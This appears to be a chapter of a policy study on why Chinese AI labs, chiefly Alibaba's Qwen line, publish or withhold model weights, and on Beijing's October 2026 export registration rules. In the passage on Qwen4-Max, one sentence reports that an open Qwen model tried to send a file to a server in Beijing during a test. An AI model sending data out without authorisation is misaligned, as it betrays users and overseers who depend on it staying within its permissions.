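Meta's published designs mattered more, at least early on. Liang's interviewer said in 2024 that most Chinese companies directly copied Llama's architecture, and Liang thought this was reasonable for a firm that wanted to launch an app quickly. Copying saved such firms months of experiments. But he estimated that Llama was two generations behind the best in training efficiency and running costs, and DeepSeek, which had to work with fewer chips, had changed the design in V2. For one important part of its calculations, V2 needed 5 to 13% as much memory as the usual design, and it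 cost about a seventh as much to run as the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.

Meta also set an example, and Li mentioned Llama first when he listed other developers that published their models. But Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024 even after Meta released Llama 3.1 that July. According to Li, R1 changed the company's mind. Z.ai already knew that a rich advertising company could afford to give models away, but DeepSeek showed that a Chinese lab that sold access to its models could do so too, and become world famous in the process.

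DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 also made it less valuable for rivals to keep their weights secret. A company loses heavily if it alone publishes its weights, but it gains a little by publishing if an equally good model is going to be free anyway. After R1, every Chinese company that sold a model of about the same quality faced a free equivalent, so it stood to gain a little by publishing. Baidu switched from closed to open models in June 2025.

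Li's account is probably right, because he had little reason to credit a rival for his own company's strategy. But one executive's recollection and the order of events cannot prove that R1 caused these decisions. Z.ai might have opened its models later in 2025 for the sake of American customers, whatever DeepSeek did. If Li is right, DeepSeek's decision to publish R1 led to some of Z.ai's releases, and keeping R1 private would have delayed open releases by more than one company.

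## Why does Alibaba publish some Qwen models and withhold others?

Alibaba has a reason to publish its Qwen models that the startups DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot lack. All four companies sell access to their models, but Alibaba also has a large cloud business, so it can rent computers to people who download Qwen for free. Even so, it has withheld all but one of the models in Qwen-Max, its top line, while publishing most of the smaller ones.

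### Free models and rented computers

A company that downloads a Qwen model still needs GPUs to run it, and Alibaba would like to supply them. In the Shanghai government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud division, described the aim as helping developers and companies of all sizes to use AI. 李's *阿里云AI大模型“狂飙”* (September 2025) reported that many firms ran open Qwen models themselves on Alibaba's cloud, in addition to the firms that paid for API calls. It also cited a survey that put Alibaba Cloud's penetration among China's 500 largest companies at 53%, and credited the open models for this. But the figure does not separate customers who came for a free model from those who would have rented Alibaba's computers anyway.

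The Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, published in spring 2026, reports that Alibaba earned most of its AI-related cloud revenue by leasing GPUs. Selling access to models brought in only a small share of cloud revenue, and intense competition kept margins low. A company in that position loses little by giving models away. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had just told investors that model access would become a key driver of the cloud business, and he had put model training and AI products into a single unit to speed up sales.

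Willow, an imaginary cloud company, shows why that plan matters. It has a small model and a flagship. Publishing either one halves Willow's profit from selling access to it, but some people who download the model rent Willow's computers to run it.

| Willow's yearly profit ($ million) | Small model | Flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Private: selling access | 10 | 200 |
| Published: selling access | 5 | 100 |
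| Published: renting out computers | 20 | 60 |
| Effect of publishing | +15 | −40 |

Willow should publish the small model and keep the flagship private. If it were just starting to sell model access, and the private flagship would bring in $80 million a year, it should publish both, because publishing the flagship would lose it $40 million in access sales but gain it $60 million in rent. If the private flagship would bring in more than $120 million, Willow should withhold it. A cloud company can therefore begin by publishing everything and later withhold its best model only because it expects to sell more access.

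The $60 million is also uncertain, because anyone who downloads the flagship can run it on another company's cloud. The figure assumes that Willow gets a third of this business. If it got 60%, its rental profit would rise to $108 million, and publishing would earn $8 million more than withholding. Publishing is also profitable only if Willow has spare computers. If American export controls keep it short of chips and its machines are already full, new customers only displace old ones. Willow would then do better to use its chips for whatever earns the most, which might be a model that nobody else can sell.

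### Which flagships did Alibaba publish?

Reports disagree about Alibaba's record partly because they use "flagship" for different models. *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race* (Ding, 2025) uses it for the Qwen3 family of April 2025, which Alibaba published, while other reports use it for the Max models. The table includes both. In most Qwen names, the first number gives the total weights, in billions unless marked T for trillions, and the number after "A" gives the billions of weights used for each token.

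| Launch | Model | Weights | Others published from the same generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Qwen2-72B | Published | Smaller Qwen2 models |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Private | Qwen2.5 models up to 72 billion weights |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Published | Smaller Qwen3 models, then a 480-billion-weight coding model |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Private | Qwen3-VL and Qwen3-Omni, for images and audio |
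| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Published | Several smaller models |
| Between February and August 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max | Private | Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Published on 12 August | Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Flash |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Private | Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December |

Alibaba has usually withheld the weights of its Max models. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* (2025) shows developers how to call that model through an API and offers no download. According to noze's *Qwen3.8-Max*, four Max models came before Qwen3.8-Max, and the line was closed from the start. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", as if Alibaba had published those. It did publish Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, but not most of the Max line. Qwen4-Max is therefore a return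 to Alibaba's usual practice, and Qwen3.8-Max is the exception that needs explaining.

Alibaba has published its smaller models more consistently. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026) reports that the company released Qwen3.8-Flash's weights on 26 August, two weeks after those of its larger counterpart. Size isn't the only factor, though. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* also lists Qwen3.6-Plus as closed and describes the two published Qwen3.6 models as less capable. It adds that Alibaba had begun charging for Qwen Code, a programming tool whose code it had given away the previous summer.

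Alibaba gives up few sales by publishing the small models. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen4-35B-A3B is about 18 gigabytes, and 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) says a compressed version runs on a single consumer graphics card. People with such a card might never have bought API access. Alibaba released the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as designed for local use. In return, Alibaba gets a very large group of developers who know its models and, as Fortune (2026) reports, download them far more often than Meta's or Google's.

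Outsiders still get a lot when Alibaba publishes only its small models. In several tests, including one of software engineering, Qwen4-35B-A3B outscored Qwen3.8-Flash, which has over 100 billion weights and had been public for little more than three months.

### The dispute inside Alibaba

Cheung and Wang mention, in one sentence of a footnote, a disagreement at Alibaba in January 2026 in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. Their source is a 30 January report in The Paper, a Chinese news outlet. They add that the split may have contributed to Zhou Jingren's departure as chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. But Zhou left that post to take charge of Alibaba's AI division, so he doesn't seem to have been pushed out.

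Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, announced his resignation on X in early March. The Financial Times reported disagreements over strategy, citing two people with knowledge of the matter and a memo to staff. Several unnamed people also told the newspaper that colleagues had worried that there was no clear way to make money from open models. Senior managers had pressed Lin over the resources used to train them, particularly after MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models that were better at coding. One person complained that Lin's team cared too much about open releases and high test scores, and that this did nothing for the cloud business.

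That directly challenges the argument that free models bring in cloud customers, but the person who said it also praised Zhou's control of the team. Alibaba declined to comment, and nobody quoted by name in the article was working there.

Other accounts of Lin's exit hardly mention openness. Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, connects it to Alibaba's habit of having teams compete on the same project, which had pitted Lin against the AI researcher Steven Hoi. Cheng (2026) reports in *Sources* that, according to one source, a reshuffle of responsibilities prompted the exit. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, had heard that Alibaba had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge, but could not confirm it.

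Wu spoke to the Qwen staff at an emergency meeting on 4 March, hours after the resignation, KrASIA reported. The next day the company denied it was scaling back open source. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reported Wu's assurances, but also said Alibaba was trying to work out how its open releases affected API sales. According to the Financial Times, by April Alibaba had released several closed models and was keeping its leading ones for cloud customers. An insider said the company would still publish advanced models in some areas.

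People at Alibaba very probably argued about revenue, since two news organisations describe the issue and the company's later releases are consistent with this. The claim that this argument drove Lin out is much less certain. It is also too simple to describe the dispute as engineers against managers. An engineer who worked with Zhou says he is highly technical, and Zhou had publicly promoted the open models only months earlier.

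### The exception in August

If the managers who cared about revenue won in the spring, they did not win for long. On 3 August Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion weights, and promised to publish them the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). Alibaba kept its promise. 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) says that ModelScope, Alibaba's own model-sharing site, announced the release late on 12 August and that Qwen also posted the files on Hugging Face.

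Alibaba still left some features out of the model it published. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the downloadable version handles only text, while the paid version also accepts images. The downloadable version takes 262,144 tokens of input by default, and users have to extend that limit themselves to reach the million tokens that Alibaba's service offers.

The licence also protects Alibaba's cloud. A company that sells access to the model, or a coding assistant built on it, must seek a separate licence if that business earns more than $50 million a year. A large rival cloud therefore needs Alibaba's permission to sell access to the model, though a hospital can run it on rented machines without asking. This is the condition Willow would want, because it steers more of the business created by a free model towards the company that paid for the training. The model's size also helps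 Alibaba, because it fills about 4,800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and most people who want to use it will have to rent computers.

In *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, Lv (2026) attributes the change to the success of other Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, in winning customers with cheap open models. On this account, Alibaba gave up some possible API profit to gain influence over the software people will build for AI agents. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst quoted by Zhang, likewise thinks a company gains more from an ecosystem around an open model than from selling API access. Neither Lv nor Zhang quotes an Alibaba executive on the reasons.

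The timing suggests that rival releases influenced Alibaba's decision. Moonshot had published Kimi K3 a week before Alibaba's announcement, and DeepSeek V4 had been free since April, so keeping Qwen3.8-Max private would have protected less income. Lv also cites analysts who expect capable open models to make it hard for closed providers to keep their prices high. Lower prices would hurt Anthropic, which charged $50 for the amount of output that Alibaba sold for $6, but they would also hurt Alibaba the next time it wanted to sell a closed model.

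### Why did Alibaba keep Qwen4-Max private?

Alibaba next withheld a model on 16 November, when it offered Qwen4-Max only through its cloud and its own apps. It gave no reason, so any explanation is an inference. Park (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, found nothing in the launch post about the model's weights, only a promise that smaller Qwen4 models would be open. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports the same promise.

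Safety is one possible reason, since Alibaba announced changes to the training at the same time. It kept training data on defensive computer security, such as finding and fixing flaws, but removed data meant to improve the model's skill at attacks. It also added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Alibaba lanza Qwen4-Max con 2,4 billones de parámetros* (Maldonado, 2026) gives the filtering as much prominence as the closed weights. Alibaba had also been embarrassed in October, when the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

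Alibaba did not say it withheld Qwen4-Max's weights for safety, and the safety measures it announced don't explain the decision well. Removing dangerous training data is one of the few precautions that still help after publication, because users can fairly easily train a model to stop refusing requests but need new data to teach it skills it never learned. One would expect a company preparing to publish a model to filter its data this way. Qwen4-Max also wasn't clearly the most capable model around. It came first in 4 of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba reported, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 beat it 67.2 to 48.5 on a test of command-line work.

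On 4 December, Alibaba published a small model built on the Qwen4 architecture, which anyone can now inspect. That makes it less plausible that Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max to hide its design, even though the design is substantially new and Qwen3.8-Max enlarged an older one. Alibaba still keeps the weights of Qwen4-Max from competitors, but those weights are the product it sells.

Money remains the most likely explanation, even though Alibaba cut the price of a million output tokens from $6 for Qwen3.8-Max to $4.50 for Qwen4-Max. A company that closes a model to charge more would be expected to raise its price, but Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion weights for each token instead of 95 billion, a 25% reduction that matches the price cut. If the cost of running the model fell by about as much, Alibaba kept its percentage margin and also prevented other clouds from competing for the sales. This fits Wu's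 plan to make model access a larger part of the cloud business. Pressure from officials also remains possible, since their draft export rules include a threshold based on a model's number of parameters.

### ByteDance's closed models

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has been more consistent. It keeps its leading Doubao models closed and uses them in a very popular chatbot, also called Doubao. According to the financial site cnyes, ByteDance launched Doubao 2.0 on 14 February 2026 and promoted it two days later during China's televised New Year gala, where viewers could win prizes by generating pictures or text with Doubao. ByteDance counted 1.9 billion interactions with its AI that day. It had added its newest models, including the video generator Seedance 2.0, to the app almost as soon as they were ready.

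A company with that audience doesn't need to publish weights to become known, which was Z.ai's main reason for doing so. ByteDance also sells cloud services, and according to the Financial Times it built its sales strategy around the number of tokens customers use. It loses a sale whenever a customer generates tokens on another company's machines. Alibaba may still earn something when customers run a model themselves, because it leases out GPUs. This difference could shrink as Alibaba sells more model access. Alibaba is also trying to build up its own consumer app, Qwen, and that same holiday season it spent 3 billion yuan on offers to get people to order food through it.

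China's commerce ministry has called in both Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limits on advanced models, and American export controls restrict the chips available to both. Neither pressure is enough to compel publication, because ByteDance has kept its leading models closed and remained one of Alibaba's most feared competitors.

ByteDance's example is less informative about companies without a famous app. A startup that closed its models might lose the attention that brings in its customers, and Alibaba might have lost developers if it had never published anything. Alibaba and ByteDance also differ in too many ways for the comparison to show exactly why they chose differently.

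Comparing Alibaba's own releases avoids some of these problems. In August it published a model with 2.4 trillion weights, and 96 days later it launched another of the same size but withheld the weights. Its cloud business, main competitors and access to chips cannot have changed much in between. The Chinese government's position may have changed, but unless officials ordered the August release or forbade one in November, Alibaba could have decided differently both times.

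## How much of the choice belongs to the Chinese government?

The Chinese government can give orders to every AI company in the country at once. Alibaba was free to decide about Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max only if officials had not already decided for it, and the same is true of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot with their models. Until 2026 the government mostly let companies publish what they liked. Officials have discussed limits since June, and on 16 October they began requiring companies to register certain technologies before sending them abroad.

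### What Beijing gains from open weights

Explanations of the Chinese government's attitude usually start with American export controls. Meinhardt and colleagues describe two shocks in late 2022. In October the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making them, and in November the release of ChatGPT led Chinese commentators to ask why the breakthrough had not happened in China. The gap in computing power is still very large. According to Cheung and Wang, the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

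A country with too few chips gains if foreigners improve its models for free. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, calls this a feedback loop, in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026 developers had put more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. That number shows Qwen's popularity, but not how many of the derivatives contain anything a Chinese lab could use.

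Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Part of Nvidia's advantage is CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. When a lab publishes its weights, Huawei can adapt its own chips and software to that model without asking permission. This makes Chinese chips more useful, but it doesn't increase production capacity, which Liang still saw as a constraint.

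Officials also want to be independent of foreign providers. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run a model offline and fine-tune it on classified data, and nobody can cut off its access. At a legal roundtable in May 2026, Gu Lingyun, who works on AI at a Beijing university, described open weights as digital infrastructure with "implications for sovereignty".

Open models could also give the government influence abroad. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang quote a law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules". This may not work, because someone who downloads Qwen doesn't have to adopt any Chinese rules and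 can switch to another model later.

Only some of these benefits require releasing the weights publicly. Alibaba could share a model privately with Huawei, and the state could order a lab to hand its weights to the army. Foreign programmers and governments, by contrast, benefit only if they can download the weights. If Beijing kept its best models at home, it would lose free improvements and goodwill abroad, but its chipmakers and agencies could still get much of the same help.

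### Did the companies move first?

Beijing's support for open source is older than today's models. According to ASPI Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, the government's 2021 five-year plan prioritized encouraging institutions to publish their code, because officials thought this sped up science and technology. Webster traces the official slogan "open source and openness" to a 2017 AI plan whose drafters could not have been thinking of large language models.

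But this encouragement was general, and companies responded to it differently. ByteDance kept its leading models closed, and Alibaba withheld most of its Max models. Z.ai's flagship was closed in 2024, and Li Zixuan credited the company's later switch to open releases to DeepSeek's R1, not to any official. The ASPI article describes a debate over openness that can divide a lab, and its author heard about one such disagreement from technicians at Moonshot. Staff there would have had little to argue about if the government had already told Moonshot what to do.

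After R1 came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described China's leaders as "seemingly surprised by their developers' success". This is an outsider's interpretation, but if it is right, officials are unlikely to have planned R1's release as part of a national strategy. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as part of such a strategy, but most of the remarks they quote about open weights date from after R1, so the government may have adopted a policy its companies had already begun.

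Even before the government had a policy, its attitude mattered. Liang would have been much less likely to publish R1 if he had expected to be punished for it. The companies made the decisions, but in a country where publishing looked safe and even patriotic.

### Xi's speech of 17 July

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard. On 17 July China's leader, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that he told his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Four days later Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) praised K3 as the largest open model in the world. Some foreign commentators concluded that China had settled on open weights.

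Webster thinks some readers of Xi's speech gave too much importance to one line. Xi set out four views on the development of AI. The first called for openness and shared benefits, but the second called for awareness of risk and for "security and controllability", and the speech closed with a warning about loss of control. Webster connects these two aims to a formula Xi used in 2014, that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. China's regulation on generative AI also requires the state to give development and security equal emphasis. On his reading, the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

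Webster's reading has held up well. The Commerce Ministry was already discussing export limits when Xi spoke. In October it proposed rules that would make some exports harder, but it promised to make open releases easy. The speech is weak evidence for any particular policy, because officials could have quoted it to support either a ban or a subsidy.

Kimi K3 is better evidence. Moonshot launched the model eleven days before it published the weights on 27 July, which gave officials time to stop the release, but they let it go ahead. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be open.

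Webster suggests that officials accepted the risk because they probably don't expect open models to help dissidents much. People in China must identify themselves to get online, and the authorities watch the platforms that reach large audiences. He thinks cyberattacks on China are more likely to change officials' minds. But a joint American and British assessment judged that recent Chinese models lag significantly in offensive cyber abilities.

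An engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another reason. The engineer said that most people lack the hardware to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States has the hardware but also has stronger models. The engineer works for a company that publishes weights, and so has an interest in this view. The argument also leaves out criminals who rent computers, and a hacker looking for one flaw may not need to run the model on a large scale.

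The government's inaction may have less flattering explanations. The ministries may have disagreed, or they may not have wanted to stop a famous Chinese model ten days after Xi had praised open source. Letting this model through does not necessarily mean that officials have decided its successors are safe.

### From a roundtable to the Commerce Ministry

The best-known proposal for limits came from Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University. At a roundtable held by the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, he suggested sorting open-source technology into three tiers. Developers would only have to file basic, general-purpose technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would either withhold core technology that affects national security or share it only within a strictly controlled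 group.

This scheme was not a ruling, and the court did not adopt it. But by late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the same logic to a general audience. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in software.

China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai for meetings that Reuters reported on 7 July. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials were considering export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open ones. They also discussed restricting the funding of AI startups and making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak a company's AI technology. According to the Trivium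 China Podcast, the Financial Times reported that the talks covered transfers of weights and training data, and a possible ban on having foreign factories make chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance.

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the talks to June and stresses that officials had decided nothing by then. That same month, Washington stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models, and China may have been responding in kind. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reports that when the Commerce Ministry published its proposals in October, its spokesperson said all the major economies already controlled exports of such technologies to some degree. But RANE notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, which would have worried officials whatever Washington did.

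### Announcement No. 48

The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October. Only one of its two parts took effect that day. Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) gives the full text.

The first part is a draft in which the ministries propose adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The ministries invited comments until 15 November. The draft creates no licensing requirement until they issue a final catalogue and put it into force.

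The second part has been binding since 16 October. Anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register on the ministry's website, and this duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that had started but were not finished. A company must register before it:

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent;
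- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- lets a foreign owner or controller take over the technology;
- does anything else for which the ministry has explicitly demanded registration.

A foreign takeover of a Chinese AI company would probably come under the third case. Meta had recently tried to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents, and ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists the deal as blocked. The last case lets officials extend the duty without writing a new rule.

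The registration form has fields for the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected price. These suit a sale to one foreign customer much better than a free download, which has no particular recipient and no price. This suggests that the ministry had technology sales in mind at least as much as free releases.

### How the draft treats open releases

The ministries want to prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that the prohibited group includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Wallstreetcn reports that it also includes models trained on China's "core data" and high-performing agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or sensitive government work. The restricted group includes AI that helps people find software flaws and, according to Caixin's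 *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models with more than 2 trillion parameters (weights).

A restricted technology normally needs an export licence, but the ministry's explanation makes a great deal depend on how the technology leaves China.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves already published weights or papers online | Outside the catalogue |
| Sells access to a restricted model through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
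| Publishes a restricted model's weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Licence needed |
| Exports a prohibited technology in any form | Banned |

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a customer in Brazil uses Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's API, the weights stay on Alibaba's computers. If Alibaba installs the model on the customer's servers, a copy of the weights goes to Brazil.

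The draft is more lenient towards published weights, even though by that reasoning they should worry officials most, since everyone can get a copy. A company must apply for a licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank, but it gets a licence automatically if it releases the same model to the whole world. The spokesperson described the automatic procedure as close to "report and export", and said the purpose was to support open-source innovation.

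Beijing may care more about losing commercial technology than about what criminals do with free models. A private deal can transfer engineers' help, training methods and product rights, and a published file contains much less of that. Officials may also value foreign users enough to accept the risk, or may have wanted to avoid a fight with the companies they consulted before publishing the draft. Wallstreetcn reports that the ministries took advice from major firms but does not report what the firms asked for.

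The October draft has the same three-part structure as Chen's proposal in May: technology that companies can export freely, technology that needs a licence, and technology that must stay in China. But Chen wanted a security assessment before anyone published frontier technology. The draft's automatic licence is much weaker, unless officials later add conditions.

### Models above 2 trillion weights

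The size limit would affect very few of the models that Chinese companies have published so far.

| Model | Total weights | Above the limit? | Weights public before 16 October? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Yes | No |

K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are over the limit, but the draft rules exempt them because anyone could already download them. If the ministries had adopted the rules in the spring, Moonshot and Alibaba would have needed licences to publish the models, which they would presumably have received automatically.

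Officials can easily check a model's size, but size is a poor measure of what a model can do. The small Qwen4-35B-A3B, for example, beat a much larger predecessor. A lab could avoid the rule by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights and training it for longer. The limit also covers the models that the fewest people can run, so it would be a poor way to keep dangerous tools from lone criminals. It makes more sense as a way to monitor China's most advanced technology.

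Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, one day after the comment period ended, and kept its weights private. For now the timing is best treated as a coincidence, because there is no evidence that officials asked Alibaba to withhold the model or that the company did so to avoid the rules. Under the draft rules, open releases would receive licences automatically, and until the rules took effect Alibaba would only have had to register. Alibaba's interest in selling model access explains the decision well enough.

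### The first registrations

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI startup, had registered and completed open releases and licensing for use overseas. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) relays the post without naming the models. DeepSeek V4-Pro is below the size limit and was already public, so DeepSeek presumably registered something else, or registered as a precaution.

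The announcement only requires companies to register. It doesn't tell them to wait for an answer, and it gives no grounds on which the ministry could refuse. Some English-language reports made this sound like permission. Stan (2026) has the headline *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) refers to an approval. The two companies' experience shows that filling in the form is quick, but it doesn't show what the government would forbid.

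The post was also obviously meant to reassure foreign customers, who had begun to worry that they would lose access to Chinese models. The account said AI companies could carry on with business "as usual". State media would be less likely to publicize a company that officials had quietly discouraged from publishing.

### Can Beijing stop releases whenever it wants?

Two weeks before the announcement, Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The draft doesn't go that far. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so.

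Webster is right that the government has this power. The leading labs have offices, staff and bank accounts in China, and their founders live there. Officials could stop a release with a phone call, and under the new rules they will often know about it in advance. If the draft takes effect, they could also become stricter without a new law. They could end automatic licences for open releases, lower the size limit, or decide that a very good coding model counts as restricted technology for finding software flaws. The last would be easy to justify, because a general model that repairs code well is usually good at finding the mistakes in it.

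Enforcement would be harder in less obvious cases. An employee could copy the weights onto a disk or upload them without permission, which may be why officials discussed using the National Security Law against leaks. A company might train its next model in a foreign data centre and argue that no technology left China. Inspectors can count a model's weights, but they would need skilled testers to find out whether the model can write new malware, and the testers might disagree. These problems would not let Alibaba or DeepSeek defy a direct order for long, but they would make a complicated rule easier to evade than a simple ban.

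It is more doubtful that Beijing wants to use its power. A ban on publishing the best models would annoy the developing countries that Beijing has just promised to help. It would also send foreign developers to Meta and take away the publicity that startups such as Z.ai and Moonshot rely on to find customers. The state planning agency, which took part in the talks about limits, also wrote the action plan for sharing AI with poorer countries. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who say the changes will not impede international exchange, which is also what the government wants foreigners to hear.

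A serious incident could quickly change Beijing's position on open releases, especially if someone used a Chinese open model to attack a Chinese power grid or bank. So could a model good enough to give China a real lead over the United States. Beijing loses little from open releases while American companies have stronger models, just as Meta lost little when OpenAI and Google were level with it or ahead.

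The government's decision would also have far more effect than any one company's. One order from Beijing could have stopped the release of both Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. If only Moonshot had withheld its model in July, people could have downloaded Alibaba's, which also has more than 2 trillion weights, 16 days later.

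## Would other developers have released equivalent models anyway?

Defenders of open weights predict that when one developer holds back a model, another will release an equivalent open-weight model. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max 16 days after Moonshot published Kimi K3, which fits this prediction. If the defenders are right, a company that keeps its weights private gives up the benefits of publishing and delays the spread of a capability by only a few weeks.

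### The case for replacement

Zuckerberg told investors in 2024 that other open models would be available "anyway", and Foundation Capital is just as confident about models at the frontier. The same expectation runs through the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which credits the success of open models to growing adoption, lower costs, a narrowing performance gap and users' desire for control. A careful version of the argument goes:

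1. Several developers, in more than one country, can build a model close to the frontier.
2. They publish for different reasons, such as fame or cloud sales, so no single change would stop them all.
3. Only one of them has to publish.
4. When a leading developer withdraws, the others gain more from publishing, because they face less competition for users' attention.

The answer depends on other companies' incentives as well as their number. When Meta stopped publishing its best models, any other company that wanted to become programmers' default choice had a better chance of succeeding.

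Sceptics reply that few organisations can train such models and fewer release the weights. Google, OpenAI and ByteDance keep the weights of their best models private, and Anthropic does so for all its Claude models. The claim that somebody else would have released an equivalent model may therefore be a prediction about five or six companies, most of them subject to the same government.

### How far open models trail closed ones

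To decide which developers count as possible replacements, we need to measure how good their models are. Researchers usually do this by taking an open model's score, finding the first closed model that reached it, and counting the days between the two.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate, based on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Measured on the day each model's weights came out, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which doesn't show a steady trend. Earlier, in *Prediction*, Dborin examined a popular chart whose trend line implied that the gap would close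 on 3 December 2026, the same date as Raschka's estimate. Across 18 benchmarks, Dborin found that the gap had stayed just under five months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how many months open models lag behind closed ones. It combines many benchmarks into one index and compares the models' scores for every day in a period. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. From January to late May 2026, the average lag was four months by this standard, and six months when Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher.

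The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), treats models like students taking an exam. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>δ − θ</sup>).

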